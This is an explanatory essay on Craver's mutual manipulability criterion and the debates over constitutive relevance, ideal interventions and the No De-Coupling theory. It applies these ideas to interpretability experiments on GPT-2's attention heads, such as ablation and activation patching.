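# Mutual manipulability as a test of which components belong to a neural network's computation

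## Mechanisms, interventions and the parts of a language model

Mutual manipulability is a criterion from the philosophy of science for deciding which parts of a system belong to the mechanism behind something the system does. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed it in 2007, drawing on experiments that test whether a part of an organism is involved in one of its activities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what trained neural networks do by finding the processes inside them, face a similar problem. Even a small language model contains tens of thousands of units, many of which respond to any given sentence, and it is often unclear which of them contribute to the model's next-word prediction.

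GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. At each word, a head assigns a weight to that word and every earlier one, which determines how much of each word's information it carries forward. In 2021 Ryu and Lewis identified four heads in GPT-2 that, at a verb, tend to give the largest weight to the verb's subject. They counted a head if it did so at least 10% more often than a rule that always picks the word just before the verb. In "The flower by the bed is", such a head links "is" to "flower" rather than to the nearer noun, "bed". A model that follows the grammar should then assign a higher probability to "blooming" than to "made" as the next word.

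These heads may be part of how the model processes grammar, but Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, set out two other possibilities. The heads might carry information about the subject that is also available elsewhere in the network, or their attention weights might be a consequence of grammatical processing in other units. Observing the heads on more sentences can't distinguish these three hypotheses, because they all predict the same weights.

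### What a mechanism is

Philosophers of science have settled on a deliberately minimal definition of a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. The phenomenon to be explained is what the whole system does.

In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) use the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. Sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, other neurons relay it, and motor neurons drive the muscles that move the worm backwards. These cells, together with their activities and connections, make up the mechanism. The worm also has parts that contribute nothing to this movement, so they are not components of the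 mechanism. The relation that distinguishes the components from these other parts is called "constitutive relevance".

In the literature, S stands for the system, ψ (psi) for what the system does, X for a part, and φ (phi) for what the part does. Saying that X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing means that the part, in doing φ, belongs to the mechanism for ψ. In the case above, S is GPT-2, ψ-ing is continuing a sentence with a word that suits its subject, X is one of the four heads, and φ-ing is giving the subject a large weight.

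Every mechanism is the mechanism of some phenomenon. Craver and colleagues point out that there is no mechanism of the worm as such, and that we say a stopped clock has parts only because we first think of it running. The same attention head can therefore belong to the mechanism for one behaviour of a language model and be irrelevant to another, so a claim that a head matters is incomplete unless it specifies the behaviour.

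One can picture a mechanism as a whole with its parts beneath it, or as a process that runs from an input to an output. For the worm, the input is the touch, the output is the backward movement, and the components are the steps in between. The process may branch and rejoin, and it may include redundant routes. A transformer, the type of network that GPT-2 is, fits the second picture easily because it takes in text and produces a prediction.

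Components are at a lower level than the phenomenon they help make up. "Level" here refers only to the relation between a working part and its whole, not to size or to which science studies what. Levels can nest. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give the example of a neuron's firing, which is a simple activity in an account of a larger mechanism but has its own mechanism in the opening and closing of ion channels. They also argue that interpretability researchers seek mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense, so the same vocabulary applies to neural networks.

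On this view, a whole and its parts do not cause one another, because a cause must be distinct from its effect, a principle Craver and colleagues take from the philosopher David Lewis. For example, a neuron's electrical pulse includes its own rising phase, so the pulse cannot cause that phase. Constitutive relevance therefore cannot simply be causal relevance between a part and its whole.

### Explaining an event and explaining a capacity

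The underlying distinction comes from Wesley Salmon, who in 1984 separated two aspects of causal explanation. The etiological aspect covers the earlier causes of an event, such as the rise in temperature that made a balloon expand. The constitutive aspect covers the processes that make up the event. As the gas in the balloon warms, the mean kinetic energy of its molecules increases, and their collisions push harder on the balloon's wall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the same contrast with two questions about memory. An answer to "How do children develop the capacity to recall episodes from their lives?" gives a history, while an answer to "How do human beings encode such memories?" breaks the process into its working parts.

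Both questions arise for a language model. We can ask why GPT-2 came to have heads that track subjects, and a good answer would cite the text it learned from and how its training progressed. We can also ask how the trained network picks a word that fits the subject, and the answer has to name heads and neurons and explain how they work together. Someone could know a lot about GPT-2's training and still be unable to say whether the four heads belong in the explanation of how it picks the word.

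Each kind of explanation also needs a way to leave out what is irrelevant. A falling barometer lets us predict a storm but does not explain it. The encyclopedia gives a parallel example for constitution: blood flow in the brain increases while people perform a cognitive task, but it does not thereby explain their performance. Salmon said little about how to distinguish relevant parts from irrelevant ones, which Craver tried to do with his 2007 criterion.

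### Ideal interventions

Correlations can mislead, so the usual test is to change one thing and see whether the other changes too. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation on this idea. Roughly, X causes Y if some suitable change to X would change Y. Most of the theory is about which changes count as suitable.

In the earlier barometer example, X is the reading, Y is the storm and Z is the atmospheric pressure that drives both. When nobody interferes with the barometer, its reading is informative about the storm, so P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y). If somebody turns the needle by hand, the link between reading and storm disappears. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such a change with a "do" operator, and P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y) because setting the reading does not affect the weather.

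Turning the needle by hand is not always enough, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks up the atmospheric pressure first and chooses the needle's position to match. Reading and storm then stay correlated even though neither causes the other. It also describes a drug that does nothing by itself, while the act of giving it has a placebo effect. Patients who take it recover more often, and the drug deserves none of the credit. Woodward's conditions exclude both cases. An ideal intervention I on X with respect to Y has to satisfy four requirements:

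1. I alone fixes the value of X, which cuts X off from its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. (The placebo fails here.)
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. (The experimenter who consults the pressure fails here.)
4. I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

A change that meets all four conditions is called "surgical", meaning that if Y changes, it does so because X did. Since the conditions refer to Y, the same act can be an ideal intervention on X with respect to one variable but not another. The size of a causal effect is the difference between the values Y takes when interventions set X to x and to x′, with the background circumstances held fixed.

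### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a series of layers. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2 and an often studied one, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in total) and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

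Heads and neurons communicate through what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. At each token position the stream is a running total: the token's original vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. A component reads from the stream, computes something, and writes by adding its result back in. If x is the state of the stream when a layer of GPT-2 small begins, then after the heads of that layer have run the state is

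x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x),

where each h is the output of one head. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and none of them depends on what the others in that layer do. What they write persists unless a later component cancels it. Later layers read the altered total, so a change to one head's output can alter the activity of any component further on, but of none that came before.

A head performs two separable operations. One determines where information comes from. The head compares the current position with the positions up to and including it, and turns the comparison into the weights described earlier, which together form its attention pattern. The other operation determines what the head moves. The head extracts a vector from each position, averages the vectors using the weights, and writes a transformed version of the average at the current position. A head's "activity" can thus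 mean its attention pattern or the vector it writes, and experiments differ in which of the two they record or change.

Neurons work on one token position at a time. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the stream. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

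After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Researchers often study a choice between two answers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), for example, traces the heads that lead GPT-2 small to predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural measure for such a choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 3 means that the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John".

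Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to the alternatives. A component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the difference, so the measure captures only effects on the choice between the two names. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, their direct contributions to the difference are also roughly additive. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the difference can grow either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, so it is worth checking the two logits separately.

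### Ablation, patching and circuits

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and seeing how the model's answer changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on some other text. Wang and colleagues prefer an average to zero, because zero is arbitrary and later components may depend on the usual level of the signal. Averaging over suitable sentences removes information that varies between them, such as which name an attention head is passing on, and keeps information that stays constant, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name.

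Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves the outputs of its components, then runs it on the other prompt with one saved output put in place of the component's own, and measures how far the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" shift. If the Colosseum prompt is the "clean" one, whose answer we want to explain, there are two directions in which to patch:

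- **Noising** copies an output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, and tests whether the original output was necessary for the answer "Rome".
- **Denoising** copies an output from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, and tests whether it is sufficient to bring "Rome" back.

The choice of second prompt determines which components the experiment finds. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre finds components that process the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would find components that process the language of the text, and might miss the ones that retrieve the building's location.

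Ablation and patching resemble in form the interventions described in the previous pages. A run of a transformer amounts to a list of equations, one for each component. Both techniques replace one component's equation with a fixed value and leave the others unchanged, which is how Pearl describes an intervention on a variable.

Wang and colleagues treat the whole model as a graph of this kind, with components as nodes and the interactions between them as edges. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To see what a circuit does by itself, they ablate every node outside it and look at the resulting logits. The philosophers' definition of a mechanism also uses the word "responsible", but the word doesn't provide a way to tell whether a given part belongs to a mechanism or a circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a working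 definition of a circuit that an experimenter can apply directly, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They accept that this definition depends on the method, since the resulting circuit varies with how the experimenter draws the graph, selects its edges and measures the match with the full model.

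## Craver's 2007 criterion

Craver set out mutual manipulability in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), a book about what separates good explanations in neuroscience from bad ones. The idea is that a part belongs to a mechanism if one can change what the whole does by changing the part, and change the part by changing what the whole does. Craver and colleagues restate it as three conditions, which together suffice to establish that X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing:

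1. X is part of S.
2. Some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing (the bottom-up test).
3. Some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing (the top-down test).

Both tests apply "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation". Someone who asks how GPT-2 continues "The flower by the bed is" wants to know about ordinary English sentences. If ablating a head alters the model's answers only when the prompt is computer code, that result doesn't count towards the head's relevance.

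Craver then made the two tests more precise with Woodward's ideal interventions:

- CR1: if an ideal intervention sets φ to φ₁, then ψ takes the value f(φ₁).
- CR2: if an ideal intervention sets ψ to ψ₁, then φ takes the value g(ψ₁).

Here f is a function from states of the part to behaviours of the whole, and g is a function in the other direction. Suppose φ is the weight that a head gives to the subject, and ψ is the logit difference between "blooming" and "made". Then f describes how the logit difference changes as an experimenter raises or lowers the weight, and g describes how the weight changes with the logit difference. Neither function can be constant, or changing one variable would not change the other, but they need not be inverses. The weight might rise steeply with the logit difference while contributing only slightly to it.

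CR2 calls for an intervention on the whole. Critics have since argued that no such intervention can be ideal, because anything that changes a whole also changes some of its parts directly. Craver's practical advice was to provide the conditions under which S regularly ψs. For example, a rat uses its spatial memory when placed in a maze, and GPT-2 outputs a next word when given a prompt. Bottom-up experiments often need the same preparation, because an experimenter can show that changing a part stopped a behaviour only if the behaviour would otherwise have occurred.

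The parthood condition is usually easy to meet in a network. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, takes it to mean that the part's activity falls within the region of space and time that the whole's behaviour occupies. By that standard, a mouse's stomach digesting food is part of the mouse's navigating a maze, although it is not a component of the navigation mechanism. Every head in GPT-2 small meets the condition, because every head runs whenever the model processes a prompt. The two tests therefore have to distinguish the components from the other heads.

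The same condition is contentious in the study of human thinking. In 1995, Ballard and colleagues asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen, using blocks from a supply area. Someone who memorised a block's colour and position together would need to look from the pattern to the supply only once, but for most blocks people shifted their gaze between the two areas at least twice. Giving people the task changed their eye movements, and they were slower and less accurate when made to keep their eyes still. Eye movements therefore seem to pass both tests, and some philosophers concluded that thinking extends beyond the brain. In *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, Baumgartner and Wilutzky object that the criterion can't settle the matter, because applying it requires already knowing whether eye movements are part of the cognitive process.

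### The experiments behind the criterion

Craver based the two tests on three kinds of experiment that neuroscientists use to connect a part with a whole. *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver, 2002) illustrates all three with research on how rodents remember places. Much of that research concerns the hippocampus, a brain structure whose removal causes profound memory deficits, and long-term potentiation (LTP), a strengthening of the connections between neurons that many neuroscientists think is crucial to memory. LTP involves the NMDA receptor, a protein that lets calcium into a neuron when a chemical signal arrives while the neuron is already active.

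An activation experiment is top-down because researchers activate the whole and measure a part. In the early 1970s O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded from neurons in the rat hippocampus while the rats navigated a maze. Certain neurons fired in bursts whenever the rat entered a particular place while facing a particular direction. Later researchers recorded from 70 to 150 of these "place cells" at once and could predict the rat's path from the recordings. Craver points out that this correlation does not establish that the cells help the rat navigate, because their firing and the navigation could both be effects of a common cause.

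An interference experiment is a bottom-up experiment that removes or weakens a part. In 1996 several laboratories reported on mice that lacked the gene for one piece of the NMDA receptor in a single region of the hippocampus. Normal mice quickly learned to swim straight to a platform hidden under water, while the altered mice swam around the pool at random. Their place cells responded to larger and less sharply defined areas, and the affected connections did not show LTP under normal conditions. This kind of evidence is difficult to interpret because deleting a gene may also harm the cells or the organisation of the brain in ways unrelated to LTP.

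A stimulation experiment is also bottom-up, but it triggers or strengthens the part. Tang and colleagues (1999) worked with another piece of the NMDA receptor, which takes mostly one form in young mice and another in older ones. They engineered adult mice to produce more receptors with the young form. The receptors passed more current, LTP resembled that of young animals, and the mice learned faster and remembered for longer than normal adults. Accidental damage is unlikely to explain better memory, and a common cause can't explain why altering the receptor alters the behaviour. Craver concludes that scientists should evaluate the three kinds of experiment together, since each can make up for weaknesses in the others.

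All three kinds of experiment have counterparts in work on neural networks. A researcher can record a head's attention weights on suitable prompts, ablate the head, or amplify its output. Craver also mentioned deprivation experiments in the 2007 book, which inhibit the behaviour of the whole and measure the parts, but he set them aside because neuroscientists rarely run them. They are easy to run on a language model, since the experimenter only has to choose a prompt that doesn't call for the behaviour.

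Scientists also identify parts without crossing levels. *Manipulationist New Mechanism*, a book chapter that defends a different account of how scientists confirm claims about components, gives the example of Hodgkin and Huxley's work on nerve fibres. They controlled a fibre's voltage, measured its current, and inferred a flow of sodium ions that they had not measured. Scientists can therefore have good evidence for a component without running both of Craver's tests.

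### Correlates, sterile effects and background conditions

Craver wanted the criterion to distinguish components from three kinds of things that can be mistaken for them. A mere correlate varies with the phenomenon without contributing to it. A sterile effect is something the mechanism produces that makes no difference to the outcome. A background condition is necessary for the phenomenon but is not part of its mechanism.

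Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote the book's discussion of blood flow in the brain. Blood flow passes the top-down test because it changes when someone performs a mental task. Craver excluded these changes from the mechanism because they fail the bottom-up test: preventing the increase in blood flow would not prevent the person from performing the task.

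The heart is the reverse case. In word-stem completion, a person sees the first few letters of a word and supplies the rest. Stopping the heart would change this behaviour, but Craver still counted the heartbeat as a background condition. The top-down test gives a reason to do so, since a calm person's heart beats in much the same way whether or not there is a word to complete. Krickel argues similarly about gravity, which affects how people copy blocks but does not change when they start copying. The parthood condition would exclude gravity anyway, because gravity is not part of the person, but the heart is, so only the top-down test can exclude it.

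### The four possible results

In the book, Craver stated the criterion more cautiously than these two examples suggest. He wrote that manipulability in both directions is sufficient to establish that a part is relevant, and that manipulability in neither direction is sufficient to establish that it is irrelevant. When manipulability holds in only one direction, Craver and colleagues consider the part's relevance indeterminate.

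The table applies this wording to four hypothetical attention heads. The phenomenon is the model's choice of a word that suits the subject of the sentence.

| Does changing the head change the model's choice? | Does changing the task change the head? | Verdict | Hypothetical head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Relevant | It attends to the subject when the model has to choose such a word, and ablating it makes unsuitable words more likely. |
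| Yes | No | Undecided | It writes the same vector whatever the prompt, but later heads work badly without that vector. |
| No | Yes | Undecided | It attends to the subject when the model has to choose such a word, but no change to it affects the choice. |
| No | No | Irrelevant | It attends to the first token whatever the prompt, and no change to it affects the choice. |

The heart is like the attention head that always writes the same vector, and blood flow is like the head that attends to the subject without affecting the choice.

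A part passes each test if some suitable intervention has an effect, so one successful intervention is enough. It fails only if no suitable intervention would have an effect, which no single experiment can show. Baumgartner and Wilutzky therefore treat the conclusion that a part is not a constituent as inductive, drawn from a representative series of experiments. For example, if replacing a head's output with its average leaves the logits unchanged, the head has not yet failed the bottom-up test, because doubling the output or patching it in from another prompt might still change them.

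### Must a component pass both tests?

In 2017 Baumgartner and Casini argued that Craver had given a complete definition of constitutive relevance. Let B stand for "changing the part changes the whole", T for "changing the whole changes the part", and R for "the part is constitutively relevant", and take it for granted that the part lies within the whole. They read the book as making two claims:

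- (B and T) → R
- not (B and T) → not R

The contrapositive of the claim about irrelevance is R → (B and T), so a part is relevant if and only if it passes both tests.

Craver and colleagues reply that this puts the negation in the wrong place. The book's claim about irrelevance is

- (not B and not T) → not R,

which concerns only parts that fail both tests. It does not combine with the claim about relevance to give an "if and only if". They add that the book repeatedly calls the criterion a sufficient condition, states it with "if" or "when" rather than "only if", and offers counterexamples to show that it is not necessary.

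Even the corrected claim yields a necessary condition. Its contrapositive is R → (B or T), so every component must pass at least one of the tests. Baumgartner and Casini made this point in 2025 and observed that it conflicts with the insistence that the criterion is only sufficient.

Their weightier rejoinder is about how Craver used the criterion. He excluded blood flow because it fails the bottom-up test, without asking whether it also fails the top-down test. That argument works only if passing the bottom-up test is necessary (R → B). Excluding the heart by the top-down test similarly requires R → T. Together, these give R → (B and T), the strong condition that Craver and his co-authors disown. Baumgartner and Casini cite other passages in which failing the criterion marks a part as a sterile effect or a mere correlate. They also appeal to the book's standard that a good explanation should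 describe all and only the relevant components. We could not use a criterion that never excluded anything to check whether an explanation met the "only" half of that standard. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, likewise took the aim to be picking out all and only the relevant components.

Before this exchange, Baumgartner and Wilutzky had already accused the philosopher David Kaplan of misreading the criterion as merely sufficient. On that reading, they argued, it would favour people who think that cognition extends beyond the brain, because a successful test would support their view but a failed one could never count against it. Krickel also states the criterion with "if and only if", as does Şerban and Holm's *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*.

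Craver and his co-authors are right that the sentence on irrelevance, as worded, requires failure in both directions. But their reading makes the argument about blood flow invalid, so Baumgartner and Casini better explain how Craver used the criterion. It is hard to find an interpretation that fits the whole book.

The difference matters for a head that responds to the input when neither ablating it nor intervening on it in any other way has an effect. If a component must pass both tests, the head is not a component, and a circuit for the behaviour should leave it out. On the wording that Craver and his co-authors defend, its status is undecided. If the criterion were only a sufficient condition for relevance and made no claim about irrelevance, both this head and one that failed both tests would be undecided.

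An undecided verdict leaves open both alternatives that Timkey and Linzen raised. The head's attention may be a by-product, and so a sterile effect, or its information may also be available elsewhere in the network, so that the answer survives the ablation. Requiring a component to pass both tests excludes the head in either case, even if the model was using the head's information before the ablation. The more permissive reading avoids wrongly excluding such a head, but a researcher who adopts it needs another experiment to tell the two cases apart, such as ablating the head together with the suspected alternative source.

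## The objection that a whole cannot be changed apart from its parts

Whether a component must pass one of Craver's tests or both matters only if scientists can carry out both. The top-down test, as stated in CR2, requires an ideal intervention on the whole. Since 2012 several philosophers have argued that no such intervention is possible in any system, because changing a whole already involves changing some of its parts. If they are right, no part could pass the top-down test.

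### The conflict with Woodward's theory

On Woodward's theory, ideal interventions reveal causes. In 2012 the philosopher Bert Leuridan pointed out that a part that passes both of Craver's tests is therefore both a cause and an effect of the whole, although Craver had insisted that constitutive relevance is not causal. Leuridan accepted this result and treated constitutive relevance as a special kind of causal relevance, as Krickel explains in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*.

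Leuridan also doubted that the parthood condition can separate components from things that merely interact with a system. In endosymbiosis, one organism lives inside another, and each can change what the other does. If a part is whatever lies within the whole in space and time, the resident is part of its host. The criterion would then count the resident's activity as a component of the host's mechanism, even though the two organisms may only be interacting.

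In 2015 Felipe Romero presented the problem as a conflict among three views, any two of which seem to rule out the third:

- If an ideal intervention on X changes Y, then X causes Y.
- Ideal interventions on a part change the whole, and ideal interventions on the whole change the part.
- A whole and its components do not cause one another.

Romero answered that the experiments that reveal components are never ideal interventions. In Krickel's summary, every intervention on the phenomenon also directly changes at least one component, and every intervention on a component also directly changes the phenomenon.

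Most philosophers who write about mechanisms refuse to give up the third view, and Leuridan's alternative shows why. Causation between a whole and its parts would run in loops, hold between things that overlap, and take no time. Ordinary causation sometimes runs in loops, but it has neither of the other two features.

### Why no ideal intervention on the whole exists

The most detailed version of the argument comes from 2016. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, illustrate it with the Mimosa, a plant whose leaves move when something touches them. The cells that drive the movement release potassium ions, the pressure inside them drops, and their tissue collapses. The potassium release appears to pass both tests, since a chemical that blocks potassium channels would alter the movement, and touching the plant makes the cells release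 potassium. The argument denies that the touch is an ideal intervention on the movement:

1. The movement cannot differ unless at least one of the activities that make it up differs. Philosophers say that the movement "supervenes" on these activities.
2. Anything that causes a change in the movement therefore also causes a change in at least one of them, such as the potassium release.
3. A single cause could change both in three ways. It could change the movement, which then changes the potassium release. It could change the potassium release, which then changes the movement. Or it could affect each by a separate route.
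4. The first two ways require a whole and its part to be cause and effect, which they cannot be. Only the separate routes remain.
5. An ideal intervention on the movement, with respect to the potassium release, must not reach the release by a route that bypasses the movement. The touch does so, and is therefore not ideal.

The same steps apply to every other cause of the movement and to every other mechanism. Some causes might change the movement through the tissue without changing the potassium release. Such a cause could be an ideal intervention with respect to the release, but it would be useless as a top-down test because the release would not change.

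An intervention that affects two variables by separate routes is called "fat-handed". Usually this is a flaw in the instrument, as with the drug that has a placebo effect, where a better-designed trial removes the problem. But no instrument could separate a movement from all the activities that make it up. Craver and colleagues therefore distinguish fat-handedness that merely happens to occur from the kind that is metaphysically necessary. They also show that the argument doesn't need supervenience, only that the potassium release is part of the movement and that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its own part.

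Bottom-up tests face a similar difficulty. An experimenter can sometimes change a part without changing the whole, because different patterns of activity in the parts can produce the same behaviour. Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, accept that such changes can be surgical but point out that they provide no evidence of constitution. An intervention that changes both the part and the whole is again fat-handed.

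How serious this problem is depends on the earlier dispute over the criterion's logical form. If passing both tests is necessary for being a component, and no part can pass, then nothing has any components. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude this and think it refutes the criterion combined with Woodward's original theory. If passing both tests is only sufficient, the criterion is true, but no part ever meets it.

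### Replies from practice

Gualtiero Piccinini finds the argument suspect simply because scientists routinely carry out top-down and bottom-up experiments. In a short blog post, *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, he replies that the critics leave out the causal relations among the parts. Changing one part affects others, and together these produce the whole's output. If someone changes the whole's input instead, this starts a causal chain that eventually reaches the part. Craver and colleagues developed a similar idea in 2021 by redescribing top-down experiments as interventions on a phenomenon's input.

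Piccinini also accuses the critics of using the wrong definition of an ideal intervention, since Craver's book has its own, adapted to parts and wholes. This charge is weaker. Krickel answered in the comments that Craver's version still forbids the intervention from changing the second variable directly. Baumgartner and Gebharter cite a proof by Leuridan that any intervention under Craver's definition is also one under Woodward's. The critics deny that the experiments are ideal interventions on wholes, not that they take place or that scientists learn from them. Piccinini's account of how the experiments work is compatible with that claim.

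A further objection concerns the "separate routes" in step 4. Pushing a cart full of groceries also moves the groceries, but Piccinini sees only one push, which can be described in two ways. Krickel replied that Woodward's theory relates variables rather than objects, so a route to one variable differs from a route to another even if a single push changes both. The argument also requires less than Piccinini supposes, because it is enough that the intervention necessarily changes both variables and that neither causes the other.

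Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, also rejects the critics' description. He argues that an intervention on a higher-level variable may change the lower-level states that realise it, because otherwise higher-level variables could not cause anything. On this view, the touch is not a true common cause of the movement and the potassium release, because it must be possible to fix the effects of a common cause independently. Baumgartner and Casini respond that the label is unimportant and offer "two-path cause" as an alternative to "common cause".

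They are right about the original definition of an ideal intervention, which excludes a second route, whatever it is called. Still, the distinction matters for what an experiment can show. The correlation between barometer and storm misleads us because someone can turn the needle without changing the weather. A whole cannot vary independently of its constituents in this way, so when one cause changes both, there is a real dependence between them. But an experimenter still testing whether a part is a constituent doesn't know which of the two situations applies.

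### Loosening the definition of an intervention

If ideal interventions on wholes are impossible, one remedy is to accept less than ideal ones. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, described a version of the theory for cases of supervenience. As Baumgartner and Gebharter reconstruct it, an intervention on X may affect Y by a second route, provided that route passes through something related to X by supervenience. The touch then counts as an intervention on the Mimosa's movement, and the potassium release can pass the top-down test.

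However, this repair creates a contradiction. The revised theory also uses the new interventions to define causation, so it again makes the movement and the potassium release causes of each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter remove the contradiction by adding the condition that X causes Y only if some possible intervention changes X strictly before Y changes. Because the movement and the activities that make it up overlap in time, neither now counts as a cause of the other, and Craver's criterion becomes consistent.

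An intervention that meets the looser definition still provides little evidence. Suppose that touching the plant changes both the movement and the potassium release. The release may be a constituent of the movement, or it may not be, with the touch simply causing both. Models of these two possibilities predict the same correlations, so the experiment is not evidence for one over the other. In the comments on Piccinini's post, Krickel added that the looser definition is useless as a test, because nobody can tell whether an intervention qualifies without already knowing whether the part is a constituent.

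Krickel proposes dividing the phenomenon into stages. A component is causally related to particular stages, but its constitutive relevance to the whole phenomenon is non-causal. For example, a change in a car's engine comes slightly before the change it produces in the car's movement. Krickel acknowledges that the turning of the wheels may not fit this account, since it changes at the same moment as the car's movement. Baumgartner and Casini suspect that a theory modelled so closely on causation does not deliver a distinctly non-causal relation. Krickel also credits Lena Kästner with a separate formulation of the original problem, and cites Kästner for the point that scientists rely on studies that are not interventions in Woodward's sense.

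Baumgartner and Gebharter kept mutual manipulability as a requirement and added a second one. To show that a set of parts constitutes a phenomenon, scientists would also have to show that every intervention on the phenomenon is fat-handed, meaning that it changes at least one part in the set as well. A year later, Baumgartner and Casini dropped mutual manipulability and built a theory on the second requirement.

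### No De-Coupling

The theory is called No De-Coupling (NDC). Its central idea is that the impossibility of changing a whole apart from its parts is what constitution consists in: constituents are the parts that no cause of the phenomenon can leave untouched. Let ψ be the phenomenon, V the set of variables under study, and C a set of activities {φ₁, …, φₙ} within V. In the version that Baumgartner and Casini gave in 2025, φ₁ is constitutively relevant to ψ if and only if some such V and C meet four conditions:

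- **Parthood:** whenever the activities in C occur, they lie within the region of space and time that an occurrence of ψ occupies.
- **Coupling:** whatever in V causes ψ also causes, by a separate route, one or more of the activities in C.
- **Minimality:** taking any one activity out of C would leave a set that fails Coupling.
- **No De-Coupling:** Coupling continues to hold however many further variables investigators add to V.

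The last condition excludes accidental couplings. Suppose someone has only ever turned a lamp and a radio off at the mains. Every cause in that person's V that silences the radio also turns off the lamp. Adding the radio's own switch to V breaks the coupling, because that switch silences the radio and leaves the lamp on. If the radio and lamp were a phenomenon and its constituent, no such switch could exist.

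This also gives NDC a way to choose between the two models of the Mimosa, which no single experiment could tell apart. If a touch, a flame and an electric shock all affect at least one of the proposed constituents whenever they affect the movement, both models can accommodate the results. But the model without constitution gives no reason why every cause should behave this way. On that model, someone should eventually find a cause that changes the movement without changing any of the proposed constituents. The model with constitution explains why nobody does. Choosing it is therefore an inference to the best explanation, or "abduction".

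NDC defines an activity as a constituent if and only if it belongs to some set that meets the four conditions. The theory therefore covers irrelevance as well as relevance. It also avoids the original objection, because it does not require an ideal intervention on a whole.

NDC also defines a part's relevance by its membership in a set, whereas Craver's criterion compares one part with the whole. Under NDC, a part is relevant if it is an indispensable member of at least one suitable set, so the result does not depend on which set an investigator chooses.

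### The example of a cruising car

Baumgartner and Casini illustrate the theory with a car. The phenomenon is the car's cruising, and its constituents are the running of the engine, the transmission of momentum to the axle, and the turning of the wheels. The car also has an air conditioner, which the engine drives, and an ashtray.

Here the set C consists of the three constituents. Cutting off the fuel slows the car by changing the engine, disengaging the clutch slows it by changing the transmission, and braking slows it by changing the wheels. Each of these causes of the cruising also changes something in C, as Coupling requires. Refuting the set would require a cause that changes the cruising without changing any of the three activities. Towing the car would not qualify, because it turns the wheels.

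The air conditioner is harder to exclude than it seems because it shares many causes with the car. For example, starting the engine starts both. But these causes reach the air conditioner through the engine, which is already in C. Without the air conditioner, the remaining parts in the set would still be coupled to the cruising, so Minimality excludes it. Minimality excludes the ashtray for the same reason. An accident can bend the ashtray and stop the car, but it stops the car by also damaging the engine.

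This reasoning needs a restriction that the four conditions do not state. Cutting off the fuel also affects the wheels, by way of the engine. If such indirect effects count, the wheels alone are coupled to the cruising, because their turning changes whenever the car's speed does. The engine and the transmission would then be as dispensable as the air conditioner. To keep all three, we have to treat each cause as acting only on the part it reaches first. Baumgartner and Gebharter had something like this in mind when they described a series of "direct" common causes, each acting on a different constituent. Without the restriction, NDC may select only the last link in any mechanism that works as a chain.

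### The cost of No De-Coupling

On Craver's criterion, one successful experiment in each direction shows that a part is a component. Two such experiments are not enough under NDC, because it makes constitution a claim about all causes of the phenomenon, including those nobody has tried. Baumgartner and Casini compare constitution to causal irrelevance, which no finite number of experiments can prove either. A single surgical experiment can establish causal relevance, but they conclude that no experiment can be as decisive for constitution, even under ideal conditions.

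Investigators can try to break the coupling by changing the phenomenon in as many ways and circumstances as possible. Each failure to break it supports the hypothesis, but there is no general rule for how many failures are enough, because that depends on the mechanism and on what scientists already know about it. A long run of failures might also reflect a lack of imagination or of suitable instruments.

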